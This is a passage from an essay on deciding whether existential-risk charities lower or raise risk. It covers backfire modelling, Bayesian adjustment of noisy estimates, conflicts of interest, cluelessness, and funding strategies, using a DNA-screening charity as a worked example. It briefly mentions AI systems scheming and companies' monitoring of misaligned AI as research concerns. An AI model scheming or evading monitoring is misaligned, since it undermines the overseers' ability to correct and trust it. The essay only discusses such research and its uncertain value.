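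Sign and scale may not be independent, though. Suppose a group has a 70% chance of reducing risk by one basis point and a 30% chance of increasing it by three. Multiplying the average sign, 0.4, by the average scale, 1.6, gives a reduction of 0.64 basis points. The correct calculation is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, which means risk increases by 0.2 basis points. The harm could be larger than the benefit if a careful version of a project stays small while a reckless version grows. One commenter on Kaas's essay raised a similar worry about AI, that the people most concerned about safety might also favour unusually dangerous approaches. Forecasters should therefore estimate the size of the harm separately from the size of the benefit.

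Rethink Priorities did this in a 2023 model that compared existential-risk projects with malaria nets and animal welfare campaigns. The model takes the chance that a project changes the risk at all, the chance that any change is for the better, the size of a success, and the size of a backfire relative to a success:

expected reduction = P(any effect) × success × (P(good) − P(bad) × relative size of backfire)

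In the most cautious of its 12 scenarios, a $100 million project has a 20% chance of having any effect, and any effect has a 55% chance of being good. The project therefore has an 11% chance of lowering the risk and a 9% chance of raising it. If a success lowers the risk by two basis points and a backfire raises it by 0.4 times as much, the expected reduction is about 0.15 basis points. The expected reduction falls to 0.04 basis points if a backfire is as large as a success. If a backfire is twice as large, the project is expected to raise the risk by 0.14 basis points.

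This is clearly better than a model that leaves out harm, but all 12 scenarios still produce a positive average, largely because of the inputs. The chance that an effect is good is at least 55% in every scenario, and the ranges for a backfire stop at the size of a success. At 55%, the average turns negative only when the backfire is more than 1.22 times as large as the success. Capping the backfire at the size of a success is reasonable for much research and advocacy, but not for projects that collect dangerous viruses. Esvelt feared that misuse could do far more damage than the natural outbreaks such work might prevent, so a donor using the model for one of these projects should put in a larger backfire.

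### The dispute over noisy estimates

An estimate built from so many guesses will contain large errors. Karnofsky proposed a way to allow for them in two posts in 2011, using calculations by Dario Amodei. In this Bayesian adjustment, a donor starts with a prior, which describes how much good charities usually do, and treats the estimate for a particular charity as a noisy measurement. Karnofsky's example uses a prior with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The adjusted figure is then

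estimate / (1 + error²)

where the error is the estimate's standard deviation. An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 becomes 5. With an error of 3 it becomes 1, and with an error of 10 it becomes about 0.1. The noisier the estimate, the more the donor relies on what is usual for charities.

In the second post, Karnofsky supposed that larger estimates come with proportionally larger errors, as they often do when people multiply guesses. If the error always equals the estimate, an estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5 and an estimate of 10 shrinks to 0.1. Past a certain point, a donor should therefore be less impressed by a higher estimate.

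Independent evidence can overcome this. A hundred independent estimates of 10, each with an error of 10, have a combined error of only 1, so the adjusted figure rises to 5. Kaas accepted this point in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, but noted that the evidence helps much less if all the observations concern one step and the others remain uncertain. For example, a donor who saw a hundred tests of the DNA software still wouldn't know whether companies will buy it.

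Kaas mainly replied that Karnofsky's argument succeeds against existential-risk charities only if the prior is extreme. In the example, a true value of 10 starts out about 10²² times less likely than a value near zero. If a coin always landed heads when the charity was excellent and was fair otherwise, it would take about 72 heads in a row to make the two values equally likely. Most people would change their minds much sooner. Shulman pointed out that a normally distributed prior also conflicts with experience. Under that prior, a charity has only a one in hundreds of billions chance of being more than seven standard deviations above the median, yet vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity spending in rich ones.

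Kaas also tried a prior that allows for more outstanding charities. Under this prior, one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Most charities aren't trying to do anything on that larger scale, so a donor could rule them out. If the donor could narrow the field to 100 charities, including one that saves 100,000 lives per million dollars, a random pick would save an expected 1,000 lives per million dollars, about as many as good international aid.

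A donor may also make an estimate too low by adjusting it for the rarity of great charities when the person who made it has already done so. If each adjustment halves the estimate, 10 would become 2.5 instead of 5.

Karnofsky replied that he had never thought the adjustment ruled out existential-risk charities in general. He meant it to rule out charities that make no strong case for their impact and rely on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. He said his prior described how one action compares with others, so it didn't imply that any particular event was nearly impossible. He also thought people who argue from such tiny chances overlook the indirect benefits of ordinary charity, which might also have a small chance of changing the long-term future.

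Kaas was right that the normal prior is too extreme to use literally, and Karnofsky was right that a large number from a shaky calculation deserves little trust. Both wanted a charity to make a good case for its impact. But their dispute was mainly about how much good a charity does, and finding out whether it does good or harm requires a different kind of investigation.

### Why the adjustment does not find harm

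With a prior centred on zero, the adjustment multiplies the estimate by a number between zero and one. That can turn 10 into 0.1 or 0.001, but never into −1. A donor's positive estimate will therefore stay positive after the adjustment, however uncertain it was.

A charity may well be doing harm even if its estimated effect remains positive after shrinking. When an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks to 0.1, there is still a 46% chance that the true effect is negative.

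Only a negative prior can make the adjusted figure negative. If the average charity of this kind scores −0.2 instead of 0, the same estimate is adjusted to −0.1. A slight change in the donor's view of the field changes the sign of the result because the estimate is so noisy that it gets little weight. With an error of 1, the prior average would have to fall below −10 to make the adjusted figure negative. For AI safety, the field's average is itself disputed, so a donor can't look up whether it is positive or negative.

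The adjustment also assumes that errors are equally likely to be too high or too low, but an estimate that leaves out harm is always too high. Collecting more such estimates makes the problem worse. If 100 analysts all overlook the same harm, their agreement makes their average look more reliable, so the adjustment shrinks it less. Kaas acknowledged that charities' estimates of their own effectiveness probably have a systematic upward bias as well as random error.

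A donor should therefore look for harm first and adjust afterwards. Suppose the DNA charity's estimate is noisy enough that the adjustment halves it. Without a search for harm, the estimate of 0.12 basis points becomes a benefit of 0.06. If the search finds that the backfire effect is 0.20 basis points, the estimate is 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.08, and halving it gives −0.04. Halving makes both estimates more modest, but it can't correct the wrong sign of the first.

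### Sempere's attempt to evaluate organisations

In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), Nuño Sempere tried to find out how useful numbers would be for evaluating charities concerned with the long-term future. He listed the questions needed to estimate each organisation's impact and answered some of them. He did not reach final estimates that could rank the organisations, because too many uncertainties remained and the organisations' results had no common unit.

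He published counts of his own errors, which few other evaluators do. An earlier evaluation of 24 grants had two significant errors and about half a dozen minor ones. Another, which judged the impact of ten prize-winning EA Forum posts, had significant errors in at least three. These counts imply a significant error rate between 8% and 30%. If errors are independent, a comparison of five charities would have a 65% chance of containing no significant error at the lower rate and a 17% chance at the higher one. The counts include only the mistakes he knew of.

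In one of Sempere's cases, the result depended heavily on who chose the inputs. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies how to feed everyone if, for example, a nuclear war blocks out the sun. Its model gave a probability of about 95% that extra money would be more cost-effective if spent on its work than on AI risk. Sempere put his own estimates into the model and got about 50%. For a gift of $100 million he got 15%, but he didn't believe that figure and thought the right one was probably higher. He still found the case for the work fairly solid because it had held up under much less favourable assumptions. These probabilities compare the cost-effectiveness of two causes and don't measure the chance that ALLFED lowers existential risk.

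When Sempere discussed harm, he used words rather than numbers. He worried that a British parliamentary group on future generations might put politicians off the subject with a clumsy early campaign, have leaders unsuited to a much larger organisation, or prevent a better group from forming. He judged that building influence early was worth these risks. He also considered whether the work of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, could encourage an AI arms race or premature regulation. He read its testimony to Congress and found most of it careful, but couldn't tell whether it had changed any policy.

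These judgements are sensible, and reading the testimony was a real check for harm, but a reader can't tell how close a call any of them was. If Sempere had written that the parliamentary group had a 5% chance of putting politicians off and a 20% chance of improving a law, someone who knew Parliament could have disputed either number. But numbers can be as subjective as words. At the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Sempere counted about five staff whose research matched his priorities and 14 who were unproductive or whose research did not match. Commenters called this "almost unfairly subjective".

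### Who pays for the analysis

ALLFED has an obvious interest in a figure of 95%. But another researcher, Anders Sandberg, made a version of the model that put the probability at nearly 100%, so self-interest can't fully explain why ALLFED's number was so much higher than Sempere's. Assessors should ask someone outside the charity to choose the inputs before seeing the charity's own.

A conflict of interest can also affect which question an analyst asks. MIRI paid for Kaas's essay and supervised the project. When a reader asked about the instructions, Kaas said that MIRI had first described the job as combining comments on Karnofsky's post into a response about the counterintuitive implications of his approach, or into whatever synthesis Kaas thought was accurate. Those instructions left room for an honest answer, and Kaas disclosed the funding and thanked Karnofsky for feedback.

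Readers can check Kaas's arithmetic, and most of it holds up regardless of who paid for the essay. Gaps in what a funder commissioned are harder to notice. The essay answers Karnofsky's doubts about huge estimates at length, but gives only one sentence to his view that MIRI's approach might raise the risk. Kaas later agreed that the essay's argument didn't address whether existential-risk charities were likely to help or harm.

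The conflict can be less direct. The nuclear forecasting study had three authors who worked for the Open Nuclear Network, an organisation in the field that would benefit if donors believed that $500 million could make these policies more likely. That is a reason to check who wrote the questions and which policies they left out, but not to dismiss the forecasts, especially since Williams and colleagues published the pessimistic answers too.

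A donor can ask to see the analyst's instructions and find out whether whoever paid for the analysis could have stopped its publication. If a charity would publish a favourable analysis but withhold an unfavourable one, a favourable analysis is weak evidence. Several donors could also jointly fund an estimate of how likely the charity's work is to raise existential risk, and by how much, since the charity has little reason to pay for one itself.

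## Deciding when the sign remains uncertain

An independent estimate of a charity's possible harm may range from a useful reduction in risk to a small increase. Even after the full assessment, the donor then doesn't know whether the charity reduces or increases risk. The donor's next step depends on why the sign is uncertain.

### A bet, a weak guess and cluelessness

Suppose engineers have tried a repair on 100 spare missile-warning computers. It fixed the fault in 95 of them and made it worse in five. If a good repair lowers existential risk by 0.1 basis points and a bad one raises it by 0.5, the expected reduction from repairing the real computer is

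0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.07 basis points

The repair is a bet with known odds. Nobody knows how it will turn out, but its sign is positive because risk reduction is a difference between probabilities.

A weakly supported best guess can still be stated as a probability, but new arguments would easily change it. Suppose two donors each think a campaign has a 55% chance of making officials more cautious rather than less. One has studied 1,000 similar campaigns, of which 550 made officials more cautious. The other has studied 20, of which 11 did. If both then learn of five more campaigns that made officials less cautious, the first donor's estimate falls to 54.7% and the second's to 44%. Most opinions about existential-risk charities rest on fewer than 20 comparable cases.

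A clueless donor, asked for the chance that a campaign lowers the risk, might give any figure from 35% to 65% and couldn't defend one over the others. This differs from thinking the chance is exactly even. Someone who finds two options exactly equal will switch to whichever becomes slightly cheaper, but a small discount doesn't settle the choice for a donor who can't compare them. *Simplifying cluelessness* (Trammell, 2019) argues that this is a real predicament that standard decision theory can't handle.

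Donors can get some idea of how firm their estimate is by recalling how it changed during the assessment. If the last five arguments each moved it by a percentage point or two, it is fairly firm. If they moved it from 60% to 40% and back, it is a weak guess. If donors had no idea how far any of the arguments should have moved it, they may be clueless.

### The argument for cluelessness

Consequentialism is the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. In *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, Lenman (2000) argued that this view can't guide anyone, because we know almost nothing about most of the consequences of our actions.

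*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) shows how bad the problem is with the example of helping an old lady across a road. The helper delays other people by a few seconds, and some of those people will conceive a child that day. The delay is enough to change which child they have, and so everything that child and its descendants do. The number of people affected grows with each generation, so the effects don't fade over time.

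The good and bad effects don't reliably cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent side effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of good, they typically add up to about 80 units one way or the other. That far outweighs a direct benefit of one unit, so the chance that helping the old lady makes the world better is close to 50%.

Greaves thinks we can help an old lady across the road with a clear conscience. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator next century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. The side effects therefore add nothing to the *expected* value of helping, even though they will probably determine its actual value.

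Lenman rejected this reasoning because it relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities when the evidence favours neither possibility. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, you could put the chance that it is red at one half, because it is either red or not. You could also put it at one tenth, because you can name ten colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but argues that some restricted version must be right, since doctors rely on similar reasoning when they interpret medical trials.

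Cases are harder when we have specific reasons to expect both good and bad side effects and no agreed way to weigh them, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness. Her main example is malaria nets. Preventing children's deaths changes the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments both that this does harm and that it does good. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so nobody has grounds for treating them as equally strong. Similarly, DNA-screening software might lead companies to dismiss the staff who check customers, or it might give a regulator a standard to adopt, and we can't assume that these effects cancel out.

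DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, an essay that shares Greaves's title, adds the problem of unawareness: people understand many possible consequences only vaguely and have never thought of others. DiGiovanni's argument has three premises. The normative premise is that preferring one action for its effects on everyone requires a reason to expect that an ideal reasoner, who could add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value. Following a sensible rule of thumb isn't enough. The conceptual premise is that someone who understands the consequences too vaguely has no reason to expect the ideal reasoner to give one action a higher, lower or equal expected value compared with another. The empirical premise is that we understand the consequences of all our actions that vaguely. DiGiovanni concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other because of its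 total consequences.

The empirical premise is the one a donor can best examine. It depends partly on the claim that indirect effects may outweigh the intended one, which is plausible for existential-risk work. Funders who helped start AI companies, for example, may have affected the world far more through the resulting race than through any safety research they paid for. The premise also depends on the claim that the effects we know about are a biased sample. Suppose a donor can list ten side effects of a charity's work, seven good and three bad. If that is a fair sample, about 70% of the undiscovered effects are good. If people notice good effects twice as readily as bad ones, the share falls to about 54%, and if they notice them three times as readily, it falls to about 44%. Nobody has measured this bias, so the donor has no firm basis for choosing among these figures.

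DiGiovanni also points to past discoveries that reversed people's views of what does good, such as MIRI's early change of mind about building powerful AI quickly. If such reversals have happened several times, there are probably more to come.

Greaves suggests representing a clueless person's beliefs as a set of probability estimates rather than a single estimate. For the DNA charity, the reasonable estimates ran from a risk reduction of 0.07 basis points to an increase of 0.08, depending on how bad a backfire would be. Greaves compares three rules for acting on such a set. Under a liberal rule, an action is permissible unless some alternative is better on every estimate, so the donor may either fund the charity or refuse. Under a restrictive rule, an action is permissible only if no alternative is better on any estimate, so both choices are wrong. Under the rule she finds most promising,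 there is no definite answer to whether either choice is permissible, which doesn't make the decision easier but may explain why such decisions are so uncomfortable.

### Replies, and where they are weak

The philosopher William MacAskill accepts that any action might do great harm through strange chains of events, but says that the chance of doing even more good than expected cancels this out. That is a good answer to the story of the old lady, but it is weaker where a donor has already found a specific side effect. If screening software led one company to dismiss its checkers, the donor should suspect that the software has other undiscovered harms of the same kind, and has no matching reason to suspect undiscovered benefits. Nobody knows whether good and bad surprises were equally likely before the discovery, though MacAskill's defenders could say they were. *The Cluelessness Objection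 Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, in which case MacAskill's answer may not work even for the old lady.

Others think the effects we know about are a fair guide to the rest. In *Clues for consequentialists*, Burch-Brown argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and that we have good reason to follow them. Lewis, a critic of DiGiovanni, similarly argues that because forecasters beat chance on hard political questions, they probably do a little better than chance at judging which actions are good.

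Forecasters learn who won an election, but no one learns whether a grant lowered the risk of extinction. DiGiovanni trusts people's judgement where they understand how something works and have repeatedly succeeded in similar cases, and argues that neither holds for an action's effects on the whole future. This objection is stronger for some charities than for others. Donors can improve their guesses about how DNA companies respond to orders because researchers can send test orders, but there is no such test yet for guesses about how people will live alongside superintelligent machines.

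Refusing to act also has unknown effects. A donor who keeps the money may let a good charity close, or may spend it on something worse. This refutes the idea that a doubtful donor should always do nothing, but it isn't a reason to give. As DiGiovanni says, having to choose doesn't mean that the consequences favour one of the options. Other moral reasons, such as honesty and compassion, still apply to a donor who is clueless about consequences. For example, a donor might refuse to pay for collecting dangerous viruses because it is wrong to expose strangers to that danger without their consent.

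The argument may also apply too broadly. Greaves points out that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children involves the same kind of conflicting reasons, and most people manage to decide without much anguish. DiGiovanni answers that cluelessness begins when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. A donor can test for this by filling in the details in several reasonable ways and checking whether the sign changes. The DNA charity currently fails this test, because the sign changes with the assumed size of the backfire. But interviews with DNA companies could narrow the range of plausible sizes, so this case is closer to a weak best guess than to true cluelessness.

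In August 2026 the EA Forum held a competition for critiques of cluelessness. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that it drew 76 essays, but the three judges' minds had "not been significantly changed", so they withheld a special prize of up to $50,000. The outcome is weak evidence that the replies fail, because DiGiovanni was one of the judges.

### Total consequences and existential risk

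Whether a charity lowers existential risk is a narrower question than whether its total consequences are good. DiGiovanni separates doubt about how good different futures would be from doubt about how well an intervention steers us towards one of them. A donor who has decided that an existential catastrophe would be terrible can set aside much of the first kind. For instance, the worry that humanity will mistreat animals or conscious machines for millions of years could be a reason not to care about preventing extinction, but it has no bearing on whether DNA screening makes extinction less likely.

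The second kind of doubt remains, because a campaign can still draw officials away from another hazard or start an arms race. But these effects depend on people and institutions that exist today or soon will, so the donor has some chance of investigating them.

### Karnofsky's near-even odds

In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Rob Wiblin asked how confident people could be that their work on AI does good, and wondered whether the odds were now more like 60 to 40 than 51 to 49. Karnofsky answered, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49," meaning that the odds were even closer to 50–50 but still slightly favorable.

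His example was research to detect and prevent scheming by AI systems. Such research might get people excited about an approach that fails, when they would otherwise have tried one that works. It might also give a company false confidence or help a malicious person control an AI. He added that someone could do harm just by annoying the wrong person at the wrong time.

Karnofsky still works on AI safety. He called it a great cause and said he was excited to work in it, but that he had to live with the possibility that his overall impact would be negative. Near-even odds can be worth taking when the stakes are high. A project with a 50.1% chance of lowering existential risk by 100 basis points and a 49.9% chance of raising it by the same amount has an expected reduction of 0.2 basis points, which is more than the DNA charity's. But estimating the chance at 50.1% rather than 49.9% takes a lot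 of confidence in one's own judgement.

His 51-to-49 odds apply to the effect on the whole future, over billions of years. He said malaria nets would also be close to 50–50 by that standard, and he probably agreed with Wiblin that 60 to 40 was more reasonable for smaller aims. Wiblin was thinking of how the work would look in 20 to 50 years, and expected most of it to make no difference either way. Existential risk over the coming decades is closer to Wiblin's standard, so a donor shouldn't apply the 51-to-49 odds directly to a charity's effect on that risk.

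Karnofsky also thought the odds would be better than 51 to 49 if everyone did far more of every kind of AI safety work, because individual mistakes would partly average out. If each of 100 projects has an independent 51% chance of doing good, and all effects are the same size, there is about a 54% chance that more projects do good than harm. With 10,000 projects, the chance is about 98%. But if every project depends on the same mistaken theory, adding projects doesn't improve these odds.

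Karnofsky told Wiblin that he works at Anthropic, is married to its president and is "not exactly a neutral party". These ties are a reason for caution about his praise of Anthropic, but they make his doubts about the work more believable, since those doubts don't help the company.

### What a funder can do

Funding on the best guess is sensible when the guess is positive and further research would cost more than it is worth. It is the obvious choice for a risky bet with known odds. A donor who is clueless about the sign may fund something too, but DiGiovanni recommends being honest about the reason. Donors who admit they support a charity because nobody has offered anything better will find it easier to change their minds when somebody does.

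When the sign is a weak guess, it is often better to pay for a test first. Suppose a project has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by 0.12 basis points and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. Funding it at once achieves an expected 0.012 basis points. If a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, and the donor funds the project only if it passes, the expected reduction is

0.55 × 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.45 × 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.042 basis points

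or three and a half times as much, before allowing for the cost of the test and the delay. But if the chance of a good effect had been 95% to begin with, it would still be 83% after a failed test. The donor would fund the project anyway, so the test would be a waste of money.

The donor should usually test the weakest step first, whether that step is part of how the work could lower the risk or how it could cause harm.

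A donor can also attach conditions that stop the work if a particular sign of harm appears. For example, the donor could pay the DNA charity in two instalments and cancel the second if companies that install the software start to catch fewer dangerous orders. The agreement should name the sign, the date of the check and an outsider to do it. Such conditions work well for harm that shows up early and can be undone. They are useless for a published recipe for a virus. They also work badly for new laws, because ending payments to a campaign group doesn't take back a power that a government has gained. Karnofsky told Wiblin that giving a government more options isn't neutral when nobody knows who will be in charge or what they will do.

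Some work lowers the risk on several views of the hazard. Suppose DNA screening lowers the risk by 0.3 basis points if the main danger is individuals who buy DNA, but raises it by 0.05 if the main danger is government laboratories, because it makes officials less worried about them. A stockpile of good masks lowers the risk by 0.1 in either case. Screening is the better choice if the chance that individuals are the main danger is above 43%. A donor who can't say whether that chance is 30% or 60% has a good reason to buy the masks. The masks do less good than screening if individuals are the main danger, and they might still fail on some view that nobody has considered.

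For AI, the hardest disagreement of this sort is about who should control it. Wiblin observed that fewer AI projects would make it easier to prevent misaligned AI, but also easier for a small group to seize power. A donor who worries about both might prefer work that doesn't push strongly in either direction, such as checking whether companies' monitoring systems work. Karnofsky would warn that this is harder than it looks, because nearly everything that affects AI policy shifts power one way or the other.

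A donor can also look for benefits to people alive today. Some people respond to cluelessness by setting aside the consequences they are clueless about and acting on the rest. DiGiovanni thinks this approach arguably favours causes with near-term benefits. Preventing a pandemic could qualify, because it would save living people whatever happens in the distant future.

The remaining choice is to hold the money for later. In 2012 Karnofsky told donors that withholding funds from SI was probably better for SI's own mission than giving. He hoped his criticism would either push SI to improve or free up its supporters' money for other approaches. But he thought the case for SI having some funding was stronger than the case for it having as much as it did.

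Waiting makes most sense when the donor expects to learn something soon. If the danger is spread evenly over the next 20 years, a two-year delay loses about 10% of a project's protection. To justify the delay, the donor must expect it to make the decision at least 11% better. That threshold is easy to meet if the sign is a weak guess and a good test is coming. Waiting makes much less sense if most of the danger comes in the next few years, or if nobody is doing the research that would settle the question. A donor who waits should write down what they are waiting to learn and by when, because otherwise they can easily keep waiting indefinitely.

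### A verdict on the DNA-screening charity

A donor who writes down a verdict can later compare it with what happened, and other people can see which part they disagree with. The donor should include how confident they are about the sign, meaning the chance that a thorough investigation would confirm it. This is different from the chance that the work makes any difference, which is about 2% for this charity.

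With a 1% chance of a backfire, the DNA charity lowers the risk overall if a backfire would add less than 12 basis points. Suppose the donor thinks it could add anything from 5 to 20, and is 65% sure that it would add less than 12. A verdict could then read:

> The charity claims that its software makes an existential catastrophe less likely by stopping people from buying the DNA for a pandemic virus. The main weakness in this claim is that someone refused by one company may be able to buy from another. The strongest evidence is that 36 of 38 companies shipped material from the 1918 influenza virus to a laboratory testing them. This shows that better screening is needed, but not that this software would provide it. The worst plausible harm is that companies lay off the staff who check customers, which could raise existential risk by up to 20 basis points. The work probably lowers the risk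 very slightly, with 65% confidence. If companies catch fewer disguised orders after installing the software, the verdict should change to "probably raises the risk". If hired attackers can easily buy the same DNA elsewhere, it should change to "probably makes no difference".
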